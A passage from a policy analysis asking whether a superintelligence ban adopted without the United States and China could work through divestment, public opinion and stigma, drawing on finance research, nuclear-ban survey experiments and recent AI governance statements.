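Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, make the main economic case against divestment. When a fund sells a share, somebody else buys it, and no money leaves the company. The sale could still matter if the new owner pushed the company to behave better, but this is unlikely, since someone who sells for ethical reasons probably cares more than the buyer. The remaining way divestment could affect the company is by raising its cost of capital.

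In their model, some investors refuse to hold "dirty" stocks and everyone else has to hold more of them. This leaves the others with less varied portfolios than they would have chosen, so they want a higher return in exchange. Berk and van Binsbergen approximate the gap this opens between the cost of capital of dirty and clean companies as:

Change in cost of capital ≈ M × D × g/(1 − g) × (1 − r²)

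M is the extra return that investors normally expect from stocks over a safe asset, D is the dirty companies' share of the stock market, and g is the share of wealth held by investors who exclude them. The last term, r, is the correlation between dirty and clean stocks, which equals 1 when they always move together. Exclusion then has no effect, because other investors treat the two as perfect substitutes and will buy the dirty stocks without a discount.

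For the American market, Berk and van Binsbergen set M at 6%, D at 27%, g at 2% and r at 0.93. The result is 0.44 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a third of investors excluded the dirty companies, it would be 10.6 basis points. They conclude that socially conscious investors would need more than 80% of the market to make a significant difference. They also studied companies that entered or left an index of socially responsible American firms. Joining the index raised a company's share price by about a quarter of 1%, too little to distinguish from chance.

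Other investors may buy what ethical investors sell less readily than the model assumes. Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices*, point out that many investors own index funds, which hold every company in proportion to its size. These funds do not buy more of a company because an ethical fund has sold it. Only active investors do, which leaves fewer buyers, so the price has to fall further. At the top of the range that Cheng and colleagues consider plausible, exclusion raises the cost of capital of the most polluting firms by 18 to 24 basis points. If green investors grew to 30% of the market, the increase would be 41 to 49 basis points, and share prices would drop by between 6% and 12.5%.

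Other research on share prices supports the idea that buyers are scarce. Chaudhry (2026) summarises a group of studies in which buying 1% of a company's shares raises their price by about 2%. In *Flow-Driven ESG Returns*, van der Beck (2022) estimated that each dollar moved from the general market into sustainable funds adds $0.40 to the value of green stocks. The evidence from boycotts is mixed. Cheng and colleagues cite one study that found weak effects on companies doing business in South Africa under apartheid, and another that found investors earned an extra 2.5 percentage points a year for holding alcohol, tobacco and gambling stocks.

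Lenders can be harder to replace than shareholders. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) studies banks that had provided about 60% of the coal industry's debt before they stopped financing coal. It compares coal companies by how much they had relied on these banks before the policies began, to separate the banks' refusal to lend from companies' falling demand for credit. Companies that were one standard deviation more reliant on these banks issued 20% less debt a year, and their power plants were more likely to close. The finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, who had praised his banks' support in 2020, said in 2023 that raising outside money was "increasingly difficult". The published version of the paper estimates that the policies prevented 0.62 gigatons of carbon emissions, down from one gigaton in the draft.

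This is the best evidence that withholding finance can shrink an industry. Green and Vallee say it works when the industry needs a lot of outside money, it borrows from banks that know it well, and most of those banks stop lending to it. They contrast coal with an American government campaign that pressed a small group of banks to drop certain businesses, which then found other lenders. Banks also have to follow their own policies, and an earlier study found that banks with policies against mountaintop coal mining kept lending to the companies involved.

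Frontier AI resembles coal in its appetite for money. It differs in who supplies the money and in how many others are waiting to.

### Who pays for frontier AI

In March 2026 OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round. Amazon had committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank had each committed $30 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia, both American companies, therefore supplied about two-thirds of the money. They also do business with OpenAI, so they had reasons to invest that an ordinary shareholder lacks.

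Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. Google and Microsoft can also fund their own AI research from the profits of their other businesses, and an exclusion list would affect those profits only if investors excluded the whole company.

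Investors from non-developer states have invested in each of the three largest independent American developers. When Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, its announcement named Singapore's GIC, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan among the investors but did not give individual amounts. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* names MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and SoftBank as participants in OpenAI's latest round. Norway's fund owns shares in thousands of listed companies, including the American technology giants.

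| Investor | Home | Invested in | Known size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Japan | OpenAI | $30 billion committed in February 2026 |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | xAI | $3 billion in February 2026, out of a $20 billion round |
| MGX | United Arab Emirates | OpenAI | Part of an $11 billion first instalment, November 2026 |
| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic | Part of a $13 billion round, September 2025 |
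| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic | Part of the same round |
| Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan | Canada | Anthropic | Part of the same round |
| Government Pension Fund Global | Norway | Nvidia, Microsoft and other listed companies | More than 1% of each of these two at the end of 2024 |

SoftBank's $30 billion was a substantial share of OpenAI's funding round, about a quarter. But for a ban to block such investment, Japan would have to join the treaty, interpret it as covering finance and pass a law restricting one of its best-known companies. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, has said he wants the company to become the leading platform for artificial superintelligence. The Gulf states are building their own AI industries with American partners and also seem unlikely to sign.

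Norway and Canada are easier to imagine in a coalition than Japan and the Gulf states, but they may have less new money to withhold than those countries do. Norway's fund mostly holds shares that it bought from other investors, and selling them would not take any cash from Microsoft or Nvidia.

### What a fund would have to exclude

Investors cannot buy shares in only the safe part of a company. Muñoz and Snyder make this point about nuclear weapons and argue that even a loan earmarked for a civilian project frees other money that the company can spend on warheads. Their list of companies therefore includes Airbus, Honeywell and Rolls-Royce, all of which have large civilian businesses.

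The same reasoning would apply to many companies in the AI industry. A fund that excluded OpenAI would have to consider excluding Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, which finance it, and Microsoft, which also owns a stake. Excluding Google's research laboratory would mean excluding all of Alphabet, including its search engine and maps. A manager who followed every such link would sell shares in many of the world's largest companies, taking a considerable risk with other people's pensions.

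In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions by the country's wealth fund while a commission reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the existing rules could force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies over their business with Israel. Norway thus relaxed one of the strictest ethical policies of any large investor when that policy might have applied to these companies.

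Funds would find a narrower rule easier to accept. A fund could exclude only companies that announce superintelligence as their goal, but those companies could stop announcing it. If the fund instead excluded companies that exceed a limit on computation, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, it would need to know the size of their training runs, which companies do not always disclose.

Narrowing the target also weakens the financial effect. Suppose investors with 10% of all wealth excluded a group of AI companies that made up 30% of the stock market and had a correlation of 0.8 with the rest. With these invented figures and M at 6%, Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gives about 7 basis points, so a company that had raised $100 billion would have to earn its shareholders roughly $72 million more a year. If the same investors excluded a single company worth 2% of the market, with a correlation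 of 0.6, the effect would fall below one basis point, because other investors could easily absorb such a small holding.

Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*), so an extra cost of $72 million would not change its research plans. But AI companies share a risk of sudden regulation, much as polluting firms share a risk of climate policy. When Cheng and colleagues assume a large shared risk, the estimated effect of exclusion on the worst polluters rises to 93 to 136 basis points, which would be about $0.9 to $1.4 billion a year on $100 billion. That might make a company reconsider a marginal data centre, but is unlikely to deter it from a project that it expects to transform the economy.

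Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that ethical investors keep their shares and vote, or put new money into projects that would not otherwise happen. In 2024, Apple shareholders voted on an American union federation's proposal that the company report on its use of AI, and more than a third of the votes cast, including those of Norway's fund, were in favor. That proposal was only a request for information. A demand that a company give up its main line of research would be much harder to pass. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders' special shares let them outvote all other shareholders.

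Lenders could attach conditions instead. Companies increasingly borrow to build data centres, and Japanese and European banks take part in some of these loans. A bank could forbid the borrower to use the building for training runs above a certain size, and demand repayment after a breach. This comes closer to the circumstances that Green and Vallee found in coal, and a fund would not have to judge a whole company. It would still depend on most large lenders setting the same terms, and many of them are American.

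### Money that returns and signals that may last

OpenAI's fundraising in autumn 2026 gives some idea of how easily AI companies can replace reluctant investors. The company sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but scaled this back after AI shares fell sharply. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* later put the round at $15 billion. OpenAI needs outside money more than most AI companies, since it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of about $10 billion. Even so, investors valued it at $1.25 trillion, almost 50% more than in March.

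Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the change in investors' mood to worries about spending on data centres and about new obstacles to building them after the American midterm elections. Investors were reacting to how they expected American politicians to affect profits. A foreign treaty might have a similar effect if it made strict American rules look more likely, but disapproval alone would give a profit-seeking investor little reason to sell.

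Anthropic's sale went ahead in the same nervous market. Possible buyers had been discussing a valuation well below earlier hopes, but the company sold far more shares than first planned, at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. Two months earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the whole industry to slow down. A coalition of advocacy groups was also suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they had knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Neither the warning nor the lawsuit appears to have deterred buyers, so the absence of a few ethical funds probably wouldn't either.

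Exclusion could also lead people outside finance to see an activity as no longer respectable. A researcher with several job offers might take notice if her own pension fund refused to invest in one of the employers. Berk and van Binsbergen's argument does not apply to this effect, because it does not depend on whether another investor buys the shares. The effect is also much harder to measure, and the weapons surveys do not measure it.

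Insurers respond to the prospect of large claims more than to shame, and some have already begun to avoid AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. A treaty that declared superintelligence research unacceptably dangerous might help a plaintiff argue that a developer had been warned, even in a country that had not signed. That could make insurance more expensive or unobtainable. A very rich company could bear the risk itself, but its smaller suppliers and the builders of its data centres might not be able to.

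Textron's case suggests that customers have the most direct influence. AI companies sell to businesses and governments worldwide, and when customers refuse to buy, the companies lose revenue that other investors cannot replace by buying shares. A few public buyers might refuse for the sake of reputation alone. For most, a government would have to forbid the purchase, and the pressure would then come from restricted access to a market.

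## Opinion experiments: whether a treaty moves the public in states outside it

A government that refuses a treaty still has to answer to its own citizens, and supporters of the nuclear ban hoped that public pressure would change governments' positions. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in the treaty, set out to turn the public against the weapons even in countries that rely on them. For this to work, people in countries outside the treaty have to support its terms, keep supporting them after their government argues against them, and care enough that officials give way.

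Dutch campaigners partly succeeded. In 2015 they collected more than 45,000 signatures asking parliament to debate a national ban on nuclear weapons. Parliament then called on the government to take part in the treaty negotiations, and the government did so although its NATO allies had urged it to stay away. But the government then cast the only vote against the finished treaty.

### When the government argues back

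In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people different texts and compare their answers, so they can attribute any large difference to the texts. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports such an experiment with 1,333 people in Japan, which depends on American nuclear protection and has refused to join the treaty. All of them read a short description of the treaty. One group of 260 read nothing else before answering the question "Do you think Japan should join the Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty?", and 75% said yes.

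Each of the other four groups first read one reason to oppose the treaty. Three of the reasons came from the Japanese government: the treaty might undermine American protection, it had no effective way to verify disarmament, and it might weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The fourth was an invented claim that 74% of people who had answered like the respondent did not support the ban.

None of these made a measurable difference, and support was between 72% and 75% in every group. With roughly 270 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a shift of a few points, but not a large one. It began on 9 August 2019, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, when Japanese opinion may have been at its firmest.

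Americans were much easier to persuade. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports a parallel experiment on 1,219 people in the United States. *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)* (Daarstad, Park and Balogh, 2023) reruns the analysis on the same data, finds no serious errors, and adds separate results for men and women.

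| Message against the treaty | Change in support (percentage points) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has weak verification and enforcement | −19.1 | −17.1 | −21.9 |
| The United States needs its weapons for protection | −17.0 | −7.5 | −27.6 |
| People like you oppose it | −10.4 | −4.2 | −17.6 |
| It undermines the NPT | −8.4 | +2.9 | −20.0 |

Without any message, about 72% of women and 58% of men supported joining, or roughly 65% overall. The argument about verification reduced support to about 46%, turning a clear majority into a minority. The effect of the NPT argument is barely distinguishable from chance. The results by sex deserve less weight because they are based on only about 120 men and 120 women per message.

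The messages lowered Americans' support for the treaty but had little effect on their dislike of nuclear weapons. Something similar could easily happen with superintelligence, since a voter can fear the technology and still think that a ban without China is a bad way to stop it. American officials could also easily reuse the two most damaging arguments, saying that joining would give China the lead and that a coalition of outsiders has no means of inspecting Chinese laboratories.

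Baron and his colleagues attribute the firmness of Japanese opinion to the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No country has a comparable memory of an AI catastrophe, so the American result is the better guide for a superintelligence ban. But Baron found in a separate study that Japanese respondents resisted messages about nuclear energy while Americans did not, so part of the difference may have little to do with the treaty.

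The two experiments show how well support for joining the treaty withstands criticism. Neither compared people who had heard of the treaty with people who had not, so they do not show whether it made anyone think worse of nuclear weapons.

### Joining alone or with the nuclear powers

Answers to a yes-or-no question about joining also don't show what people assume other countries will do. In September 2020 the polling company Kieskompas asked 1,603 Dutch adults to rate several conditions for joining the nuclear ban separately, so a person could agree with more than one.

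| Condition for Dutch membership | In favour |
|---|---|
| Only when all nuclear-armed states join | 59% |
| Only when other European NATO members join | 49% |
| Regardless of what allies do | 48% |
| Never | 13% |

Hardly anyone rejected the treaty outright, but the most popular condition for joining was one that nobody expects to be met soon. Among people under 31, though, 59% favoured joining regardless. At least 7% of the whole sample must have agreed both that the Netherlands should join only if all the nuclear powers did and that it should join whatever its allies did, which suggests that some of these opinions were not very settled.

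German opinion also depends on what the great powers do. Political Violence at a Glance's *What Europeans Think About US Nuclear Weapons* describes a survey in which both the public and political elites supported removing American nuclear weapons from Germany as part of an agreement between the United States and Russia. The elites were less willing than the public to support removing them unconditionally.

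A superintelligence treaty signed only by non-developer states would face the same difficulty. It would probably be worse in the United States, where people would be asked to give up a lead they believe their country has. Support for a worldwide ban is weak evidence that people would support joining a ban that China has refused.

### Whether officials listen

Japanese politicians have for years been able to ignore a large public majority in favour of joining the nuclear ban. *Grappling with the TPNW*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy experts, reports that 71% of the public but only 28% of members of parliament favoured joining in the summer of 2021. The public majority may be weaker than it looks. When a University of Tokyo survey of 2,000 people, with waves in August 2024 and February 2025, offered a neutral answer, about half favoured joining.

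The best experimental evidence on officials concerns the use of nuclear weapons. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) gave fictional intelligence memos to British parliamentarians and to British and American government employees in policy roles. The memos reported either high or low public support for a nuclear strike. In one scenario, Iran had killed thousands of people with missiles and chemical weapons, and reports of high support made every group more willing to endorse a nuclear response. In another, North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon, and the reported level of support influenced British government employees but had no statistically significant effect on the parliamentarians or the Americans.

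Officials therefore pay attention to public opinion on serious security questions, though perhaps less once an adversary has broken the rule. Many in Washington already see the race with China that way. The comparison is loose, because deciding within hours how to respond to an attack is very different from deciding whether to join a treaty.

### What Americans say about superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's claim that 64% of Americans oppose superintelligence until it is safe combines two poll answers. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults for the institute and defined "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". In the survey, 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, and 34% would allow it once someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made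 safe. The second group might support a conditional ban but turn against it if a company persuaded them that its system was safe.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He was apparently relying on the finding that only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. But in the same poll, 16% wanted superhuman AI developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. And 59% considered competition with other countries a good reason to develop it, which is the argument an American government would use against a foreign treaty.

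Support for a ban also depends heavily on which alternatives the survey offers. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters, drawn from opt-in online panels.

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
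| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban on more powerful systems, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Bryson Gillette | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI? | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe |

Most voters seem to want someone to control AI, and choose a ban mainly when the alternative is no rules. The same survey asked about banning local data centres, using identical wording for the ban each time. Support fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with safety rules. A president who opposed a superintelligence treaty could therefore win over much of the public by offering domestic safety standards instead.

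The 82% result shows that Americans widely accept the principle, but respondents could agree with it without accepting any trade-off. Gallup did present a trade-off, and still found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred speed. But slower development is a vaguer drawback than losing to China, which Gallup's question did not mention.

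In September 2026 Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that more than two-thirds of voters agreed with the Sanders–Casar proposal. Because the bill pairs its ban with a pause, a voter who wanted only the pause might have agreed.

### Treaties and the Chinese public

Polls on international agreements are less common. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 American adults in the summer of 2025 and found majorities in both parties for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% of voters supported international coordination on AI standards and 26% opposed it. Most of the domestic measures in that survey had much more support, and coordinating standards with allies would require much less of the United States than a ban would.

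The most useful experiment covers both developer states. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. In this conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal favoured safety or innovation, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked at the national or international level. Comparing thousands of these choices shows how much each feature matters.

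Across all seven countries, people chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that favoured innovation. They chose international rules only about three points more often than national ones. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general, but their preference for safety over innovation was too small to rule out chance.

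This pattern is awkward for a stigma-based treaty, because the treaty would appeal most to people in countries that do not need persuading. People with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs also cared less about safety relative to innovation than others did. If officials resemble that group, they may be harder to persuade than the public.

However, the preference for international rules was stronger for proposals about military AI than for those about AI in the workplace or policing. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people favour cooperation where the danger most obviously crosses borders. Extinction would affect every country, so a question about superintelligence might draw more support for international rules, even in the United States.

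The Chinese results need particular caution. Respondents in China may not believe that a survey is anonymous, so a stated preference for national control could be sincere or just a safe answer. The conjoint format helps a little, because respondents can choose between invented proposals without directly criticising the government. But survey companies' usual online panels may miss poorer and rural people, and even an accurate measure of Chinese opinion would be little evidence of how far the leadership feels bound by it.

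### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to test a superintelligence treaty signed only by non-developer states. Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary which countries joined a proposal or whether a rival complied. An experiment in the United States and China could vary both by randomly assigning people to four groups.

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| Baseline | A description of superintelligence, with the main arguments for and against building it |
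| Foreign ban | The baseline text, and news that 100 countries have banned it without the United States or China |
| Rival joins | The foreign-ban text, and news that the other developer state has joined and inspectors confirm that it is complying |
| Government reply | The foreign-ban text, followed by the respondent's own government arguing against the treaty |

Everyone would then say whether their country should stop its companies from building superintelligence. The gap between the baseline and foreign-ban groups would measure the effect of other countries' disapproval alone. If opinion moved only in the rival-joins group, people would be responding to reciprocity, and a treaty without the developer states would do little to change their minds. The government-reply group would show whether any gain in support lasts after the kind of criticism that greatly reduced support in the American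 nuclear experiment.

Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of four groups, or 6,400 per country, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift from an even split. The American nuclear experiment had about 240 people per group and could reliably detect only shifts of around 12 points.

Researchers should also ask people how likely they think a disaster is, and whether they would be ashamed if their country built superintelligence. A treaty joined by a hundred governments might change someone's mind about the danger without making the work seem disgraceful. In China, researchers could show people a list of statements and ask only how many they agree with. They could then estimate support for a sensitive statement without learning any individual's answer.

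People can say they support a ban without making it a priority when they vote. To measure priority, an experiment could ask respondents to rank AI against inflation and health care, or offer them the chance to send a real message to their representative. A second interview a month later would show whether the effect had faded, as the effects of reading a single text often do.

A survey cannot reproduce years of campaigning. Baron and his colleagues expected each new ratification and each meeting of the nuclear ban's members to remind the Japanese public that its government was refusing to join. By February 2025, after several years of such reminders, Japan had still not joined the treaty.

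## What states have done about AI without the United States and China

Governments have twice tried to set international rules for AI that the leading powers did not want. The first attempt covers autonomous weapons and borrows much of its method from the mine ban, so it is the closest thing to a test of whether stigma works on AI. The second covers frontier models and began only in September 2026.

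### The campaign against autonomous weapons

A coalition of non-governmental organisations, including some that had campaigned for the mine ban, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. It first wanted states to ban fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. It now asks for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can properly control, and regulate the rest. Talks began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that states consider especially cruel or indiscriminate.

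*How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), a study of campaign strategy, compares the effort to ban autonomous weapons with the successful campaigns against anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers. The laser ban looks like the better precedent because it also came before the weapon had spread. The great powers accepted it even though a Chinese company was already offering a blinding laser for sale. The comparison is limited, however, because a blinding laser does only one thing and armies could keep the lasers they use to measure distance, while autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any drone, ship or missile.

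The study concludes that the campaigners modelled their strategy on cases unlike their own. It advises them to seek a duty to keep people in control of weapons instead of a ban on a class of machine, and to argue from human dignity. Better software might one day enable machines to recognise civilians, but the objection that machines should not decide who dies would remain. Drafters of a superintelligence ban face the same difficulty in defining what to ban, because a level of ability is no easier to isolate than a function.

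The campaign has still won over most governments, at least formally. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on resolutions about autonomous weapons. The resolutions mainly asked for reports and consultations and did not prohibit anything.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against | Abstained |
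| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against | Abstained |

About 160 states were in favor, far more than the third of states at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to cascade, yet the United States switched from yes to no. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden in the meantime, so the switch probably reflects American politics more than any weakening of support abroad. But if one election could override the norm, it was not firmly established in the United States.

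Russia says the existing law of war is enough. China's position is more ambiguous. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It has since defined unacceptable weapons narrowly, as ones that nobody can switch off and that keep learning in ways people do not expect. Few armies would want such weapons, so China can speak in favour of a ban without giving up much that its army is likely to build.

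The votes in New York had little effect on the Geneva conference of November 2026, which put the subject off until 2028. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Delegates had to negotiate informally to get around the veto. The United States, which had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before, proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Early on the Saturday morning, the delegates agreed on a text that does not say whether the eventual rules will be binding.

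Two EU diplomats told Politico that five middle-sized states (Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel) had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. South Korea and Japan are supplier states, and Hunt and Sobel want a superintelligence ban to begin in Britain. If these governments will not accept binding limits on weapons that already exist, campaigners may struggle to persuade them to sign a ban that would go much further.

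### Why no group of states has broken away

Earlier campaigns quickly moved negotiations out of the Geneva talks. In May 1996, states in the same convention only tightened its rules on mines. That October, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban, and they signed it fourteen months later. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions in November 2006, and states adopted a treaty banning them in May 2008.

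In December 2021, states meeting in Geneva failed to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that a representative of the campaign against these weapons called the forum a dead end. He suggested that willing states agree first and then press the others, as had largely worked with mines. Adevărul's *„Roboţii ucigaşi”, motiv de ceartă între ţările din ONU* reported that another campaigner, Clare Conboy, expected a country such as New Zealand or Austria to start talks outside the UN. Neither country has started such talks in nearly five years. Austria took the issue to the General Assembly instead, and in 2026 both were among the seven countries still proposing negotiations in Geneva.

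Military value is a likelier explanation for their patience than the weakest-link problem, which does not apply because a partial treaty would still protect some civilians, as the mine ban did. A drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, and Russia's war in Ukraine, which drove five states out of the mine treaty, has made European governments wary of giving up any weapon that Russia keeps. The mine ban also gained British and French support a few months before states signed it, whereas Britain opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons and France is hesitant.

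A consensus forum can also keep its critics from leaving by making small concessions each time. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. A state that walked out now would look impatient, because the forum in Geneva has promised something by 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to the Los Angeles Times, but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. Her view has some merit, because rules that Russia and the United States helped write would apply to the armies that matter most. But after more than a decade of talks, neither country has shown much interest in writing them, and activists say that armies have already used drones that can strike without human control.

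This is a discouraging precedent for a superintelligence ban. The campaign against autonomous weapons is well organised, majorities in the General Assembly are sympathetic, and a treaty would have practical benefits even if only some states joined. Even so, no government has been willing to lead breakaway negotiations.

### The Norwegian and Finnish call

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the joint statement on frontier AI that prompted Brakel's demand for limits on companies. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text. The statement launched with 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Other leaders may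 still add their names.

The signatories want companies to test models before releasing them and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The statement is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency, defines no thresholds and requires no testing.

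The proposal also does not ban superintelligence, a word that does not appear in the text. Requiring tests before release implies that companies will keep training and releasing models. The thresholds come closest to a limit, but crossing one would lead only to a meeting. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency inspects nuclear plants, but it also promotes civilian nuclear power, and the United States and the Soviet Union both helped to found it in 1957. The comparison suggests a body that supervises AI development and includes the great powers, rather than a ban adopted without them.

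The United States and China are not to blame for the mild wording of the Norwegian and Finnish call, because neither signed it and a joint statement needs only its signatories' consent. The drafters of the nuclear ban used the same freedom to write an absolute prohibition, but the governments behind the call asked for testing and standards.

Some of them may have kept the text moderate, hoping that the United States or China would sign later. But many want more AI, if they can trust it and share in it. The call warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Most of the states that wrote the nuclear ban did not want a bomb. Frontier AI will be harder to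 stigmatize in countries that are trying to obtain it.

Chatham House called Britain "noticeably absent" from the launch. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised in his speech to the General Assembly to lead work on a global agreement, and he plans to pursue it through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Burnham also announced a partnership with Washington to detect cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI* (2026). Because Britain relies on American cooperation, it has a reason to prefer a forum that includes the United States.

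Britain has since moved closer to the organisers. On 12 November its AI minister and his Norwegian counterpart agreed to look for ways the two countries' initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026), but neither step involves a ban.

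Campaigners thought the call was too weak but disagreed about what should be done instead. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws and threaten executives with prison, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

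In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), the Future of Life Institute's president, asked every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and bar from its market any that fail basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. He did not repeat the institute's demand to prohibit superintelligence itself. A halt to recursive self-improvement would at least target conduct rather than a level of ability.

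### Paris and Bridgetown

President Emmanuel Macron brought companies into the same effort on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, signed it at its launch, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

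The Paris Call is more detailed than the Norwegian and Finnish text. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists its main commitments. Governments, researchers and developers would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They would publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Developers would disclose known risks, admit qualified outside experts and keep a way to shut their systems down. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who pays for large-scale harm, including across borders.

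The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it lacks means of enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or penalties. The opening lines of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) express a common interest in building advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all". A ban on superintelligence would contradict at least part of that statement.

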